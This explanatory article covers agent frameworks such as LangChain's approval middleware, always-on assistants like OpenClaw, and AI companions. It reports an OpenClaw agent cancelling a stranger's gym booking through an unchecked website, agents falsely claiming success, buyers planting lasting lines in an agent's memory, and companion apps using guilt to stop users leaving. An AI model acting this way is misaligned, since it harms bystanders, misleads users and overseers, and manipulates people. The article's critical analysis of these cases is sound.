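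LangChain's *PIIMiddleware* searches text for patterns that indicate personal data. It has built-in detection for five types: email addresses, credit card numbers, web addresses, IP addresses and MAC addresses. When it finds one, it can stop the run with an error, replace the text with a label, hide part of it, or replace it with a code. The same email address always produces the same code, so a developer can count a buyer's messages without seeing who the buyer is.

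Runkle's announcement also mentions phone numbers and social security numbers, but these are not among the five types. In LangChain's example, the developer has to supply the pattern for phone numbers. Patterns like this would not catch a sentence such as "the flat is empty until six", which a bystander may care about more than an email address.

The *human-approval* middleware pauses the run when the model requests a tool that the developer has listed. According to LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, a person can then approve the call, edit its arguments, reject it with an explanation, or respond in place of the tool. The last option is for tools that only put a question to the user. If someone used it to turn down an offer, the model would receive the refusal as a successful result of `accept_offer` and might tell the buyer that the sale had gone through.

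### The bicycle agent in code

The following sketch builds an agent that needs the user's approval before it accepts an offer. It leaves out the code for the other four tools and the connection to the classifieds site.

```python
from langchain.agents import create_agent
from langchain.agents.middleware import HumanInTheLoopMiddleware
from langchain.messages import HumanMessage
from langchain.tools import tool
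from langgraph.checkpoint.memory import InMemorySaver
from langgraph.types import Command

@tool
def accept_offer(price: float, collection: str) -> str:
    """Accept a buyer's offer for the bicycle."""
    if price < 50:
        return "Not accepted: the price is too low."
    return site.accept(price, collection)

agent = create_agent(
    model="openai:gpt-6.1-sol",
    tools=[create_listing, read_messages, send_message,
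           find_free_time, accept_offer],
    system_prompt="Sell the user's bicycle. Ask for $80. "
                  "Check with the user before promising delivery.",
    middleware=[HumanInTheLoopMiddleware(interrupt_on={
        "accept_offer": {"allowed_decisions": ["approve", "reject"]},
    })],
    checkpointer=InMemorySaver(),
)

config = {"configurable": {"thread_id": "bicycle-B417"}}
request = {"messages": [HumanMessage("Deal with any new offers.")]}
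result = agent.invoke(request, config=config, version="v2")
print(result.interrupts)  # the offer that awaits approval

# After the user has approved the offer:
answer = Command(resume={"decisions": [{"type": "approve"}]})
agent.invoke(answer, config=config, version="v2")
```

`InMemorySaver` keeps checkpoints only while the program is running, so a real assistant would use a database. The $50 limit is in the function and applies even if the user approves a lower offer by mistake. It is not in the system prompt, so the model cannot reveal it to a buyer. The approval step covers only `accept_offer`. The model could still write "it's yours for $60" with `send_message`, and the buyer might reasonably consider that a deal.

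A developer could spare the user some questions by adding a condition, such as pausing the run only for prices below $80. LangChain evaluates the condition again when the run resumes. If the condition no longer calls for a pause, the tool runs and the framework ignores the user's decision, even a rejection. A condition based only on the price in the call is safe because that price stays the same, but comparing it with the best offer so far is risky because another buyer may make an offer while the run is paused.

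By default, when the model requests several actions at once, the application returns the user's decisions as a list in the same order. Since version 1.4.6, developers can have the agent ask about each action separately, with an identifier for each question, and LangChain recommends this for new agents. But if the application sends several answers together and one is invalid, some of the approved tools may run while their questions still appear unanswered. Answering those questions again would run the tools a second time.

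### Why developers leave frameworks

Critics argue that frameworks hide too much of what reaches the model. In *Building effective agents*, Anthropic advised developers to start with a provider's own interface, because a framework's extra layers can obscure the prompts and responses and make errors harder to trace. Frameworks can also add a lot of text to the input. According to LangChain's *Changelog*, a turn with the default agent in Deep Agents, a ready-made harness the company builds on `create_agent`, took 5,395 input tokens until version 0.7 cut this to 1,895 in July 2026. LangChain did this by removing a general prompt, shortening the tool descriptions and making a planning tool optional.

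LangChain reported no loss of quality on its own tests. If that is right, every default turn had included about 3,500 tokens that made no measurable difference and that the developers using the harness had not written. A developer who installed the update received an agent with different instructions.

Developers also complain that they outgrow the ready-made parts. Octomind, a company that makes software-testing tools, used LangChain for more than a year before removing it in 2024. Its engineers wanted to change an agent's available tools during a run, but found no good way to do so in LangChain.

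In September 2025 LangChain conceded that its original agents, and the hundreds of similar frameworks that followed, gave developers too little control over what goes into the model. As a result, it wrote, developers were "graduating off of the abstraction for any non-trivial use case". The company had spent two years adding options, such as ones for changing the prompt, the messages, the model and the steps before and after each call. Eventually there were so many, and so many depended on each other, that they were hard to use together. Runkle also acknowledged that the abstractions were sometimes too heavy and that the package had become unwieldy.

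LangChain made the first admission while introducing middleware as the solution, so it had a reason to emphasise the old problem, and it did not say how many developers had left. The admission is still good evidence because it concerns the company's own product and agrees with what outside critics had said. Runkle's figure of 90 million downloads a month does not contradict it. Downloads indicate that many programs include the package, but they do not measure whether it improved those programs, and automated systems often download a package again each time they rebuild a program.

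Middleware solves the problem that Octomind described, since a hook can now change the list of tools before each model call. But some of the old difficulty remains in another form, because LangChain now offers 22 kinds of ready-made middleware, and some work properly only in a certain order. For example, if the human-approval middleware comes after the retry middleware and each action has its own approval question, the user can have to approve a failed call again on every retry.

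Developers also complained that updates broke their programs. With version 1.0, LangChain promised no breaking changes until 2.0, but a later 1.x release of `langchain-core`, the package that contains the common formats, changed how tool calls arrive while the model is still writing them. LangChain listed this under "Breaking changes" and warned that older applications might stop updating what they show the user. Programs that wait for the complete result were not affected. Deep Agents has not reached version 1.0, so the promise does not cover it. Its version 0.6 saves checkpoints in a format that earlier versions cannot read, so a developer who goes back to one of them may lose the state of unfinished tasks.

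Both frameworks are still changing quickly. LangChain 1.4, released in September 2026, added built-in support for the Model Context Protocol. If a server requests more information during a call, LangGraph can now pause the run and ask the user for it. LangChain 1.5, released by November, included a test version of middleware that uses a model to block risky tool calls. Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* dates LangGraph 1.2.24 to 20 November 2026.

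### Dividing a job among several agents

Frameworks also let developers combine agents. In an *orchestrator-worker* design, one agent splits a job into parts, gives each part to a worker agent and combines the results. In a *handoff*, one agent passes the whole conversation to another, for example from an agent that answers questions about the bicycle to one that bargains. In a *group chat*, several agents read and add to the same record.

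LangGraph supports the orchestrator-worker design with a feature called `Send`. Suppose eight buyers have written about the bicycle. One node lists them, and LangGraph then starts eight copies of a worker node, each with one buyer's messages. The workers summarize the messages in parallel, and a reducer joins the eight summaries into one list. The developer does not need to know the number of buyers in advance.

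This gives each worker a short context with only the information it needs, which can keep the rent deadline from a worker that bargains. The separation can also do harm, because a worker has only the instructions that the orchestrator passes on. If the orchestrator leaves out the rule about delivery, the effect is the same as when a summary loses it.

Parallel workers can also make conflicting decisions. If all eight workers can call `accept_offer`, two may sell the same bicycle at the same moment. In a safer program, the workers only report offers, and a single node accepts one after they have finished.

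Running several agents also costs more than running one. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its multi-agent research system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. The extra cost can be worthwhile for a broad web search, where the parts are independent and the result is valuable, but it is hard to justify for the sale of a $60 bicycle.

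### Other kits, and writing the loop by hand

The main alternatives differ in what the developer writes and in how much the model decides.

| Kit | What the developer works with | What determines the next step |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Agents with instructions and tools, checks on inputs and outputs, and handoffs | Mostly the model, which can hand over to another agent |
| Claude Agent SDK (Anthropic) | The harness of the coding agent Claude Code, with tools for files and commands | The model, within permission rules |
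| Agent Development Kit (Google) | Agents run by a model, and workflow agents that run other agents in sequence, in parallel or in a loop | The model or the developer's code, depending on the kind of agent |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Agents, and graphs that connect them | The model within an agent, the graph between agents |
| CrewAI | Agents with a role, a goal and a backstory, who receive tasks as a "crew" | The order of the tasks, or a manager agent |
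| Deep Agents (LangChain) | A harness with files, helper agents and summarisation | Mostly the model |
| Handwritten loop | The provider's interface and ordinary code | Whatever the developer programs |

Some of these kits start with very little, and the developer adds tools. The Claude Agent SDK and Deep Agents start with a capable general agent, and the developer may need to remove some of its tools. For example, a seller's assistant doesn't need to run commands on a computer, and a buyer's message could lead it to misuse that ability.

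In CrewAI, developers describe agents much as they would describe staff, for instance as an experienced negotiator who never reveals a client's limit. This makes a program easy to read, but the description is only text in the prompt, so it does not give the agent experience or prevent it from revealing the limit.

The kits also differ in how closely they tie developers to one company. Anthropic designed its kit for Claude models, while LangChain works with models from many providers. LangChain's common interface does not make those models interchangeable, and since May 2026 Deep Agents has had "harness profiles", which change the prompts, tools and middleware to suit a particular model. LangChain can also tie developers to its own services, since helper agents that work in the background while the user keeps talking to the main agent require LangChain's deployment service.

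Code libraries besides LangChain have middleware too. TanStack AI's can store the result of a tool call and reuse it when the model makes the same call again, according to TanStack's *Built-in Middleware*. This saves time when the result never changes. But an agent that checks the messages for one listing makes the same call each time, so it could keep receiving yesterday's messages and miss a new offer.

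A handwritten loop avoids hidden prompts and unwanted updates, and the developer can read all of it. It suits an agent that has a few tools and finishes while the user waits. If the agent has to wait overnight for an answer, the developer must also save the record, note which call is waiting, and make sure a restart does not repeat an action. LangGraph does the first two, but preventing repeated actions remains partly the developer's job in either case.

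The choice of harness can also affect how well the model performs. SWE-agent, a system that researchers at Princeton University released in 2024, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo special commands for viewing and editing program files. With these commands, the model solved 18% of the problems in a software benchmark, compared with 11% when it used an ordinary command line. Newer models appear to need less help. In 2025 members of the same group released mini-SWE-agent, a loop of about 100 lines of code that gives the model only a command line. They reported that a newer model using it solved about 65% of a different set of problems, so the scores are not directly comparable.

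Both results come from programming, where agents get far more feedback than they would in a sale. They show that tool design matters, but not that one framework is better than another. Better tools might help a selling agent find the right message or date, but its deployer could not tell from a higher benchmark score whether the agent waits for approval before accepting an offer.

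## Personal assistants that run all the time

Most agents work on one task and then stop. An always-on personal assistant stays available to its user for months and deals with whatever comes up. It is an agent with four features:

- *Persistent memory*: it keeps information from one conversation to the next.
- *Standing access*: it can use the user's accounts, such as email and calendar, at any time.
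- *Several message channels*: people can reach it through more than one service, such as WhatsApp, email and a web page.
- *Unprompted work*: it can start a task without a new message from the user.

A calendar reminder is not an agent, although it seems to have all four features. The calendar stores the event, can access the user's account, can notify the user by phone or email, and does so without a prompt. But the user set the time and wording in advance, and no model chooses what happens next. An always-on assistant could notice an email that moves Saturday's bicycle viewing to Sunday and ask the user whether to change the entry.

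A chat assistant with memory is closer to meeting the definition. It may remember that the user is selling a bicycle and have permission to read their email, but it does nothing until the user opens the app and types. If its developers add scheduled tasks and more channels, it gradually becomes an always-on assistant.

The features also make each other riskier. A wrong note in a chat assistant's memory leads to a wrong answer, which the user can correct. The same note can lead an always-on assistant to send a wrong email while the user is asleep.

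### OpenClaw's gateway and files

OpenClaw is the best-documented assistant of this kind, since anyone can read its code and manual. It runs on the user's computer or a rented server and works with models from several providers.

OpenClaw's central program is the *gateway*, which runs continuously. According to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026), its main jobs are to keep connections to messaging services and model providers open, check who is connecting, and route each message to the right session. A user can therefore ask the agent on Telegram to arrange a bicycle sale, then follow its progress in a browser at home. The gateway also runs the timers that start the agent when nobody has written to it.

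The assistant's character, rules and memory are in text files in a folder called the workspace. The first two columns of the table follow OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, and the last shows what the files might contain for the bicycle sale.

| File | What it holds | Possible contents |
|---|---|---|
| `AGENTS.md` | Operating instructions and rules | Check with the user before promising delivery |
| `SOUL.md` | Persona, tone and boundaries | Be brief and polite with buyers |
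| `USER.md` | Preferences and facts about the user, written as instructions | Prefer viewings on Saturday mornings |
| `MEMORY.md` | Lasting facts and decisions | The bicycle is for sale as listing B417 |
| `memory/2026-11-27.md` | Notes from one day | A buyer offered $60 and asked about the brakes |
| `skills/` | Instructions for particular kinds of task | How to post and edit a listing on the classifieds site |

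The first three files go into the model's context in every session. `MEMORY.md` should load only in private conversations with the user, because loading it in a group chat could expose its contents. The agent can search older daily notes when it needs them.

If `MEMORY.md` exceeds its size limit, the full file stays on disk but the model receives a shortened copy, so a fact in the omitted part has no effect unless the agent looks it up. `USER.md` has a limit of only 4,000 characters.

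A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts and templates, while a tool is a function the software can run. A skill for the classifieds site might include an instruction to read a buyer's earlier messages before replying, but the agent still needs tools to read and send messages. Users can write skills or install other people's, some of which are malicious.

### How the assistant remembers

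The agent writes to these files as it works. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the software also reminds the agent to save important information before compacting a long conversation. This happens in a turn that the user does not see, and the agent adds its notes to that day's file.

The reminder reduces the loss of instructions during compaction but cannot rule it out, because the model still selects what to save. The model could record the $60 offer and leave out the rule about delivery. OpenClaw's developers advise users to check the saved notes when they need to be sure a fact was saved.

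A background process called *dreaming* later moves material from recent notes into `MEMORY.md`. It scores each item and promotes those that came up often enough and in response to different searches. It leaves out material from untrusted sources and writes a summary of its changes for the user to review. Frequency is a reasonable guide to which facts are useful, but the process might never promote a rule that matters only once a year.

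OpenClaw's developers also recommend that a note about a permission include its conditions, such as who gave it and when it expires. "The user agreed to deliver to Anna on 28 November" is safer than "the user agrees to deliver", which the agent might apply to the next buyer.

### Heartbeats and scheduled jobs

OpenClaw originally had two kinds of timer. The *heartbeat* prompted the agent to go through a checklist in the file `HEARTBEAT.md`. According to OpenClaw's earlier documentation, it did this every 30 minutes by default, or every hour for people who logged in through Anthropic. A *scheduled job*, or cron job, ran at a set time, for example to produce a briefing at seven every morning.

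Heartbeats ran in the agent's main conversation, so the model had the recent messages in its context. A scheduled job could run in a separate session, use a different model and send the result to a chosen channel. This costs less because the context is shorter, but the session lacks anything the user mentioned only in the main conversation. If the user gave the delivery rule in the main conversation and the agent never saved it, a job that answers buyers overnight would run without that rule.

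When an agent found nothing to report during a heartbeat, it replied with a fixed marker and the gateway suppressed the message. According to OpenClaw's earlier documentation, the gateway dropped the whole reply if the marker came at the start or end and the remaining text was no longer than a set limit, 300 characters by default. If an agent had included a real warning such as "the buyer has withdrawn" alongside the marker, the user would not have received it.

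According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, later versions replace the separate heartbeat with ordinary scheduled jobs. The upgrade converts each existing heartbeat into a job, and a new installation starts with one job, the "Proactive check", which usually runs every 30 minutes. It waits until the agent is idle and sends its findings to the owner in a private message. The user can change or delete this job.

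At that rate the agent checks 48 times a day. If the files and recent conversation total 10,000 tokens, the checks send the model 480,000 tokens a day even when nothing happens.

OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the default instructions for new assistants, lists reasons to contact the user, such as an important email, an event less than two hours away, or more than eight hours since the assistant last said anything. It also lists reasons to stay quiet, such as having no news or it being between 23:00 and 08:00. The assistant should stay quiet when the two lists conflict, so it should not send a message after eight hours of silence if it has no news. Only an urgent item overrides the quiet hours.

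The quiet-hours rule in the template does not stop the checks, because the model has to run before it can apply the rule. A user can instead schedule the job to run only during certain hours. This saves the cost of the night-time checks, but an urgent email that arrives at two in the morning waits until the job runs again.

Frequent checks can also encourage an agent to find something to do. Nous Research's Hermes, another agent with heartbeats, has a prompt to discourage this. According to the company's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the prompt tells the agent to reply briefly and stop if nothing important has changed.

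### An agent that edits its own instructions

OpenClaw's agents can change their own workspace files, including the rules in `AGENTS.md`. The default instructions encourage an agent to update `AGENTS.md` or the relevant skill when it learns a lesson, because anything it does not write down is lost after a restart. According to OpenClaw Launchpad's *OpenClaw SOUL.md Guide*, the official template for `SOUL.md` contains the line "This file is yours to evolve" and an instruction to inform the user of any change.

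Self-editing lets an assistant improve without any change to the model. Suppose the assistant learns from an error message that the calendar needs a date instead of the name of a day. It can correct the call at once, but it may make the same mistake next week unless it adds a line about the date to a skill.

Storing instructions in files the agent can edit also makes mistakes last longer. Suppose the user allows delivery to one buyer, and the agent replaces the rule in `AGENTS.md` with "the user allows delivery". This turns an exception into a standing rule and deletes the original. An instruction dropped during compaction mostly affects one session, but a bad edit affects every later session that loads the file, and no error message alerts the user.

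Other people can influence the files too. If a buyer persuades the agent to save a line, that line may affect its behaviour long after the conversation has ended. OpenClaw tries to limit this by recording where changes to `USER.md` and `MEMORY.md` came from. If it classes a file as untrusted, it leaves the whole file out of the automatic context. This protects the user from the harmful line, but the agent also loses the file's useful contents until someone fixes the file.

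The user could make the workspace read-only, but then the agent couldn't save its notes there before compaction. A less restrictive precaution is to keep a history of the files. If the version-control program Git is installed, OpenClaw sets it up for new workspaces. The user can then compare versions and restore an old rule, but only if someone saves versions regularly and looks at them.

For these reasons, `AGENTS.md` is a poor place for a limit that must hold. OpenClaw's developers state that memory "does not enforce policy" and direct users to approval settings and sandboxing, which confines the agent to a closed-off part of the computer. The settings are outside the workspace, but an agent with unrestricted control of the machine may still be able to change them. A limit is firmer when another service enforces it. For example, a calendar account can give the agent permission to read but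 not to write.

### How independent the agents were in practice

The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied in February 2026 had all the features of an always-on assistant. Each ran continuously on a cloud virtual machine, and people could reach it by email and through the chat service Discord. Some used Claude Opus, and others used Kimi K2.5, a model anyone can download.

Setting up these assistants took a lot of human work. An agent named Ash could not register for an email account through a browser. People completed the registration, but the browser tool then failed to log in on the provider's website. The team switched to command-line programs, and Cursor, a separate coding assistant, helped them get past a series of obstacles. Ash's first email arrived the next day.

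The agents sometimes solved such problems alone. One set up an email service over several hours by comparing providers, finding suitable programs and correcting its wrong assumptions. But the paper describes reliable self-configuration as the exception. A page from the same laboratory, Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, describes the agents more favorably, as continuously installing the tools they need and fixing the bugs they meet. The paper is better evidence of how often this worked, because it also reports the failures.

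Even after setup, users still started most of the agents' actions. A user would notice that a job had not run and restart it, or tell the agent to check its email. Some agents had no working scheduled jobs for the first few days. Their memory between sessions was also fairly unreliable.

The agents hardly ever used their timers to pursue a long-term goal, although they could have listed steps on the heartbeat checklist, worked on one every half hour and added new ones as they found them. The researchers had to spell out in English the behaviour they wanted, and found this closer to ordinary programming than they had expected.

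These observations come from six agents, two model families and an early version of the software, so they are weak evidence of how often an assistant in late 2026 would take the initiative. They do show that an assistant can run continuously for weeks and do almost nothing that its user did not ask for.

An agent that waits for instructions can still go too far once it has one. In August 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) quoted a message from an OpenClaw agent that was trying to book its user a place through an Australian gym's website. The agent had found that the site did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tried cancelling the reservation of the first person on the waiting list, and told the user that he had moved from fourth place to third.

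The message is the agent's own account, and Shapira's team found that agents sometimes falsely report success. If the message is accurate, the user made an ordinary request and the agent chose a harmful way to carry it out. OpenClaw's current default instructions permit anything the user asked for, but require confirmation before destructive actions the user did not ask for. Cancelling a stranger's reservation should therefore require confirmation, but the model has to identify it as a destructive action the user did not request.

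### From Warelay to OpenClaw 2.0

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. It then had several other names, including Clawdbot, which he dropped in January 2026 after trademark complaints from Anthropic. It has been called OpenClaw since 30 January.

Interest grew quickly that winter, helped by Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in the same week. Shapira and colleagues report that Moltbook had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks, although registered agents were not necessarily active. By 2 March, 247,000 people had starred OpenClaw on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Wang, Ba and colleagues later reported more than 330,000 stars. Starring a project is more like bookmarking it than installing it, so stars measure attention better than use.

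In February, Steinberger announced that he would join OpenAI and that a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, would take over the project. In China, Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on OpenClaw, and by May Microsoft was testing a desktop version internally.

In March the Chinese government moved to restrict the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing the risk of leaked or deleted data, among other concerns. Local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres nevertheless announced measures to build an industry around the software.

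OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026. According to the announcement, it had 933 contributors, 569 of them new, and included more than 16,000 sets of changes, about half of all the project had ever accepted. Before that, the developers had published 106 releases in 230 days, or about one every two days, so a user who installed each one would have had little time to learn how it behaved before the next arrived.

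OpenClaw 2.0 made the assistant much easier to install. It finds AI subscriptions and models already on the user's computer, and the user completes the set-up by talking to the assistant. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) also lists changes to memory, skills, automations and security. Several people can now work with one agent in a shared session, so a colleague can take over a task without losing its context.

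The developers' own examples are modest. In one, the assistant watches an inbox for emails from a school and messages the parent when homework is due. In another, the user's brother asks which iPad the user bought for their father, and the assistant finds the receipt and replies.

Critics objected to OpenClaw's default settings. The technology news site The Register pointed out that the sandbox is off unless the user turns it on, that OpenClaw stores passwords and access keys unencrypted, and that shared sessions do not separate users at the file or network level. An organisation that wants more separation could use NanoClaw, an alternative that runs each agent in isolation.

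These defaults matter more now that OpenClaw is easier to install. Earlier in the year, one of its maintainers warned people who could not use a command line that the software was too dangerous for them. Version 2.0 makes it easier for those people to install, and they are the least likely to know to turn on a sandbox. An OpenClaw agent running on a personal computer can by default reach all the files, passwords and services there. Shapira's team avoided this by running their agents on separate machines and connecting only the accounts they chose.

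### OpenClaw and the providers' assistants

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic offer personal agents with a similar purpose, but the companies make many of the decisions that OpenClaw leaves to its users.

| | OpenClaw | The providers' agents |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | On the user's computer or a server they rent | On the provider's computers |
| Choice of model | The user can choose among several providers | The provider's own models |
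| Instructions and memory | Text files that the user can open, edit and copy | Part of the provider's service |
| Limits on actions | The user has to set them up | The provider sets some of them in advance |
| When the user's computer is off | The assistant stops, unless it runs on a server | The assistant continues |

The provider's limits are probably safer for most people. Anthropic blocks unapproved purchases for all Claude Duet users, including those who don't know what a sandbox is. OpenClaw users can build the same protection, but they may not realise it is missing until the agent has bought something.

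The provider's limits also apply to people who don't want them. A user can set OpenClaw to spend up to $20 without asking, but Claude Duet would still ask. The provider can also change the rules later. OpenClaw users can keep an old version, read the code and move their files to another computer, although they then have to deal with security problems themselves.

The two kinds of assistant can also differ in how often they check for news. OpenClaw checks every half hour by default, while Claude Duet's checks can be a few hours apart. OpenClaw users can change both the interval and the rules for when the agent should write.

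An assistant that runs at home may still send data elsewhere. If OpenClaw uses a model hosted by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, it sends that company the workspace files and any emails the agent reads. Only running the model on the user's own machine avoids this, and the model's quality is then limited by what that machine can run.

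## Companions: assistants built for a relationship

A companion's main service is the relationship. A scheduling assistant may reply kindly to a user who mentions a bad week, but its job is still to manage the calendar. One way to tell them apart is to imagine each with a blunt, impersonal tone. The scheduling assistant would still be useful, but the companion would lose most of what people use it for.

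A product's purpose affects how people use it. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) analysed app-store reviews. Loneliness came up in 19.5% of reviews of Replika, a companion app, but in only 0.4% of reviews of ChatGPT, although the two had almost the same average rating.

Many people use companion apps for more than companionship. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to fictional characters, including ones created by other users. Of the 331 who still used chatbots about a year later, 42% described using them as a supportive companion and 41% as a tool or assistant. More than half described several kinds of use.

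### How developers build a companion

De Freitas's team built a test companion called Jessie to resemble the commercial apps. A *persona prompt* gave the model its name and character. The first version of the prompt described Jessie as creative, very talkative and able to talk for hours. After pilot tests, the team made Jessie caring and friendly but less enthusiastic.

Jessie's memory was a summary of at most 200 words. After every ten messages from the user, the software had the model update the summary with what it had learned, such as that the user was stressed about work. If the user was silent for two minutes, the software prompted the model to send a message checking in. With a timer like OpenClaw's, a companion could send a message like this the next morning.

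Voice is another choice in designing an assistant. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI gave 981 adults ChatGPT for four weeks, either as text or with one of two voices. System prompts made one voice neutral and professional, and the other more expressive and emotionally engaging. People spent an average of 4.4 minutes a day with the text version, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one.

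Developers can also change the model itself. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used a steering vector to adjust how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user. A steering vector *v* is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a kind of behaviour. Adding *λv* to that activity while the model runs produces more of the behaviour as *λ* increases. The study randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to a month of conversations with models at different values of *λ*.

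A company's targets influence all these choices. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they usually gain when people stay longer. A company could make its companion clingy without intending to, by testing two persona prompts and keeping the one that produces longer sessions. Training can have a similar effect, because models trained on users' preferences may learn to flatter them (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*).

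### What happens when the user says goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each app and say goodbye after four exchanges. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The rate was 13.5% for Chai, 26.5% for Character.AI, 31% for Replika, 57% for Talkie and 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no such replies.

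The audit measured how often these replies occur but did not establish why. The companies may have rewarded them, or the models may have imitated clingy characters from fiction. Flourish's result suggests that developers can avoid such replies.

In a separate experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a test companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The software gave each person one of six replies at random, and they could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

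| The companion's reply | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Role-play in which it grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
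| A plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

People stayed because the hint made them curious or, in some cases, because the pressure made them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely.

The largest effect was about 80 extra seconds in a single session, so the experiment does not show that such replies make people dependent. The replies may not benefit the companies either, because in a later experiment the same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

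### Do companions help lonely users?

The argument that they do has three premises:

1. Talking to a companion reduces loneliness.
2. The reduction lasts.
3. The companion does not displace contact with other people.

The first premise has good support over short periods. In 2023 De Freitas's team randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes with an AI companion, another person, YouTube or nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among the 54 people who talked to the AI, and from 38.4 to 31.3 among the 46 who talked to a person. Both changes were about a quarter of a standard deviation. YouTube had no significant effect, and people who did nothing became lonelier.

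The other person in this experiment was a stranger on the internet, so the standard for human company was low. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes another study, in which texting a human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. That comparison may have favoured the humans, since participants had met their peers briefly beforehand and the chatbot may have had no memory of earlier sessions.

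The evidence for the second premise is much weaker. De Freitas's team also ran a week-long experiment in which 314 people talked to Jessie for 15 minutes a day and 362 only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness fell by about six points during an average session. Over the week it fell in both groups, and no faster in the group that talked to Jessie. That group's scores fell by only about one point a day, so most of the relief from each session had probably gone by the next.

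Fang and colleagues' trial lasted longer, but everyone in it used ChatGPT, so the researchers cannot separate the chatbot's effect from that of holidays or the season. Average loneliness fell very slightly. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers controlled for their starting scores. The regression coefficients were 0.03 for loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4, and 0.10 for dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers did not assign people to light or heavy use, so people may have talked to the chatbot more because they were becoming lonelier.

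People assigned a personal topic each day ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics (0.03), but less dependent on the chatbot (−0.06). Among heavy users, practical and factual topics were associated with more dependence than free conversation. These results do not fit the idea that personal conversations create the most dependence. A general assistant can therefore raise some of the same concerns as a companion.

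A longer study suggests that loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single survey question. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but the researchers found no significant effect of chatbot use on connection.

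On the third premise, Zhang and colleagues found signs of displacement. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who used chatbots more intensively at follow-up spent less time with others in person (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent more time with others reported higher well-being (0.14). Multiplying these coefficients gives an indirect association of about −0.02, so a user whose chatbot use is one standard deviation above average would have very slightly lower well-being by this route (about 0.02 standard deviations).

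The researchers measured chatbot use and time with other people in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which came first. Someone whose friends have moved away may see fewer people and then turn to a chatbot.

The argument also assumes that results from ordinary volunteers apply to lonely people. De Freitas's team did not select participants for loneliness, and users with few social ties may respond differently. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among users with small social networks who seek emotional support from companions. For older adults, *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three small trials and found no significant effect on loneliness, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out either a large benefit or serious harm.

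An AI companion can probably make a lonely evening easier, but there is no good evidence that it makes people less lonely over a year. Temporary relief can still be worth having, especially for someone with little human contact for the companion to replace. A better study would randomly assign lonely people to an AI companion, a human peer or neither, and follow them for at least a year.

### When a companion can also act

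None of the experiments above gave a companion access to people's money or accounts, so they can't show how much authority users would give one or whether users would later regret it. Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it (0.13). The researchers measured trust at the end of the trial, so the dependence may have come first.

There is still reason to expect extra risk from a system that is both a companion and an agent. Deployers often require the user's approval before an agent spends money, which works best when the user judges the request independently. If a companion has been recommending a purchase all evening, the user may approve it because they trust the companion, and the approval step then provides little protection.

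A companion with tools could also displace human contact more directly than a chatbot, which does so mostly by taking up the user's time. For example, a companion that manages a user's calendar and answers their invitations might decline a dinner with friends because the user sounded tired, and the user may never learn they were invited.

The same knowledge can also protect the user. A companion that remembers the rent deadline could warn the user before an expensive purchase, while a separate shopping agent might not have that information. Keeping the companion away from all practical matters would lose this benefit. A compromise is to let it read the calendar or bank balance but not send replies or make payments.

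### Advice on a purchase that benefits the maker

Suppose the user has sold the bicycle for $60 and asks their companion whether to spend the money on its premium plan, which adds a voice and a longer memory. The $60 would go to the companion's maker. The user has talked to the companion every evening for six months, and their rent is due on Friday.

The companion could honestly mention some benefits. In Fang and colleagues' trial of ChatGPT, people who used voice were slightly less lonely and dependent than those who used text, though the differences shrank with heavy use. A good answer would include those facts, say that the trial tested a different product, remind the user about the rent and suggest waiting. If the companion instead replied that it would hate to forget the user, it would be using the relationship to make a sale.

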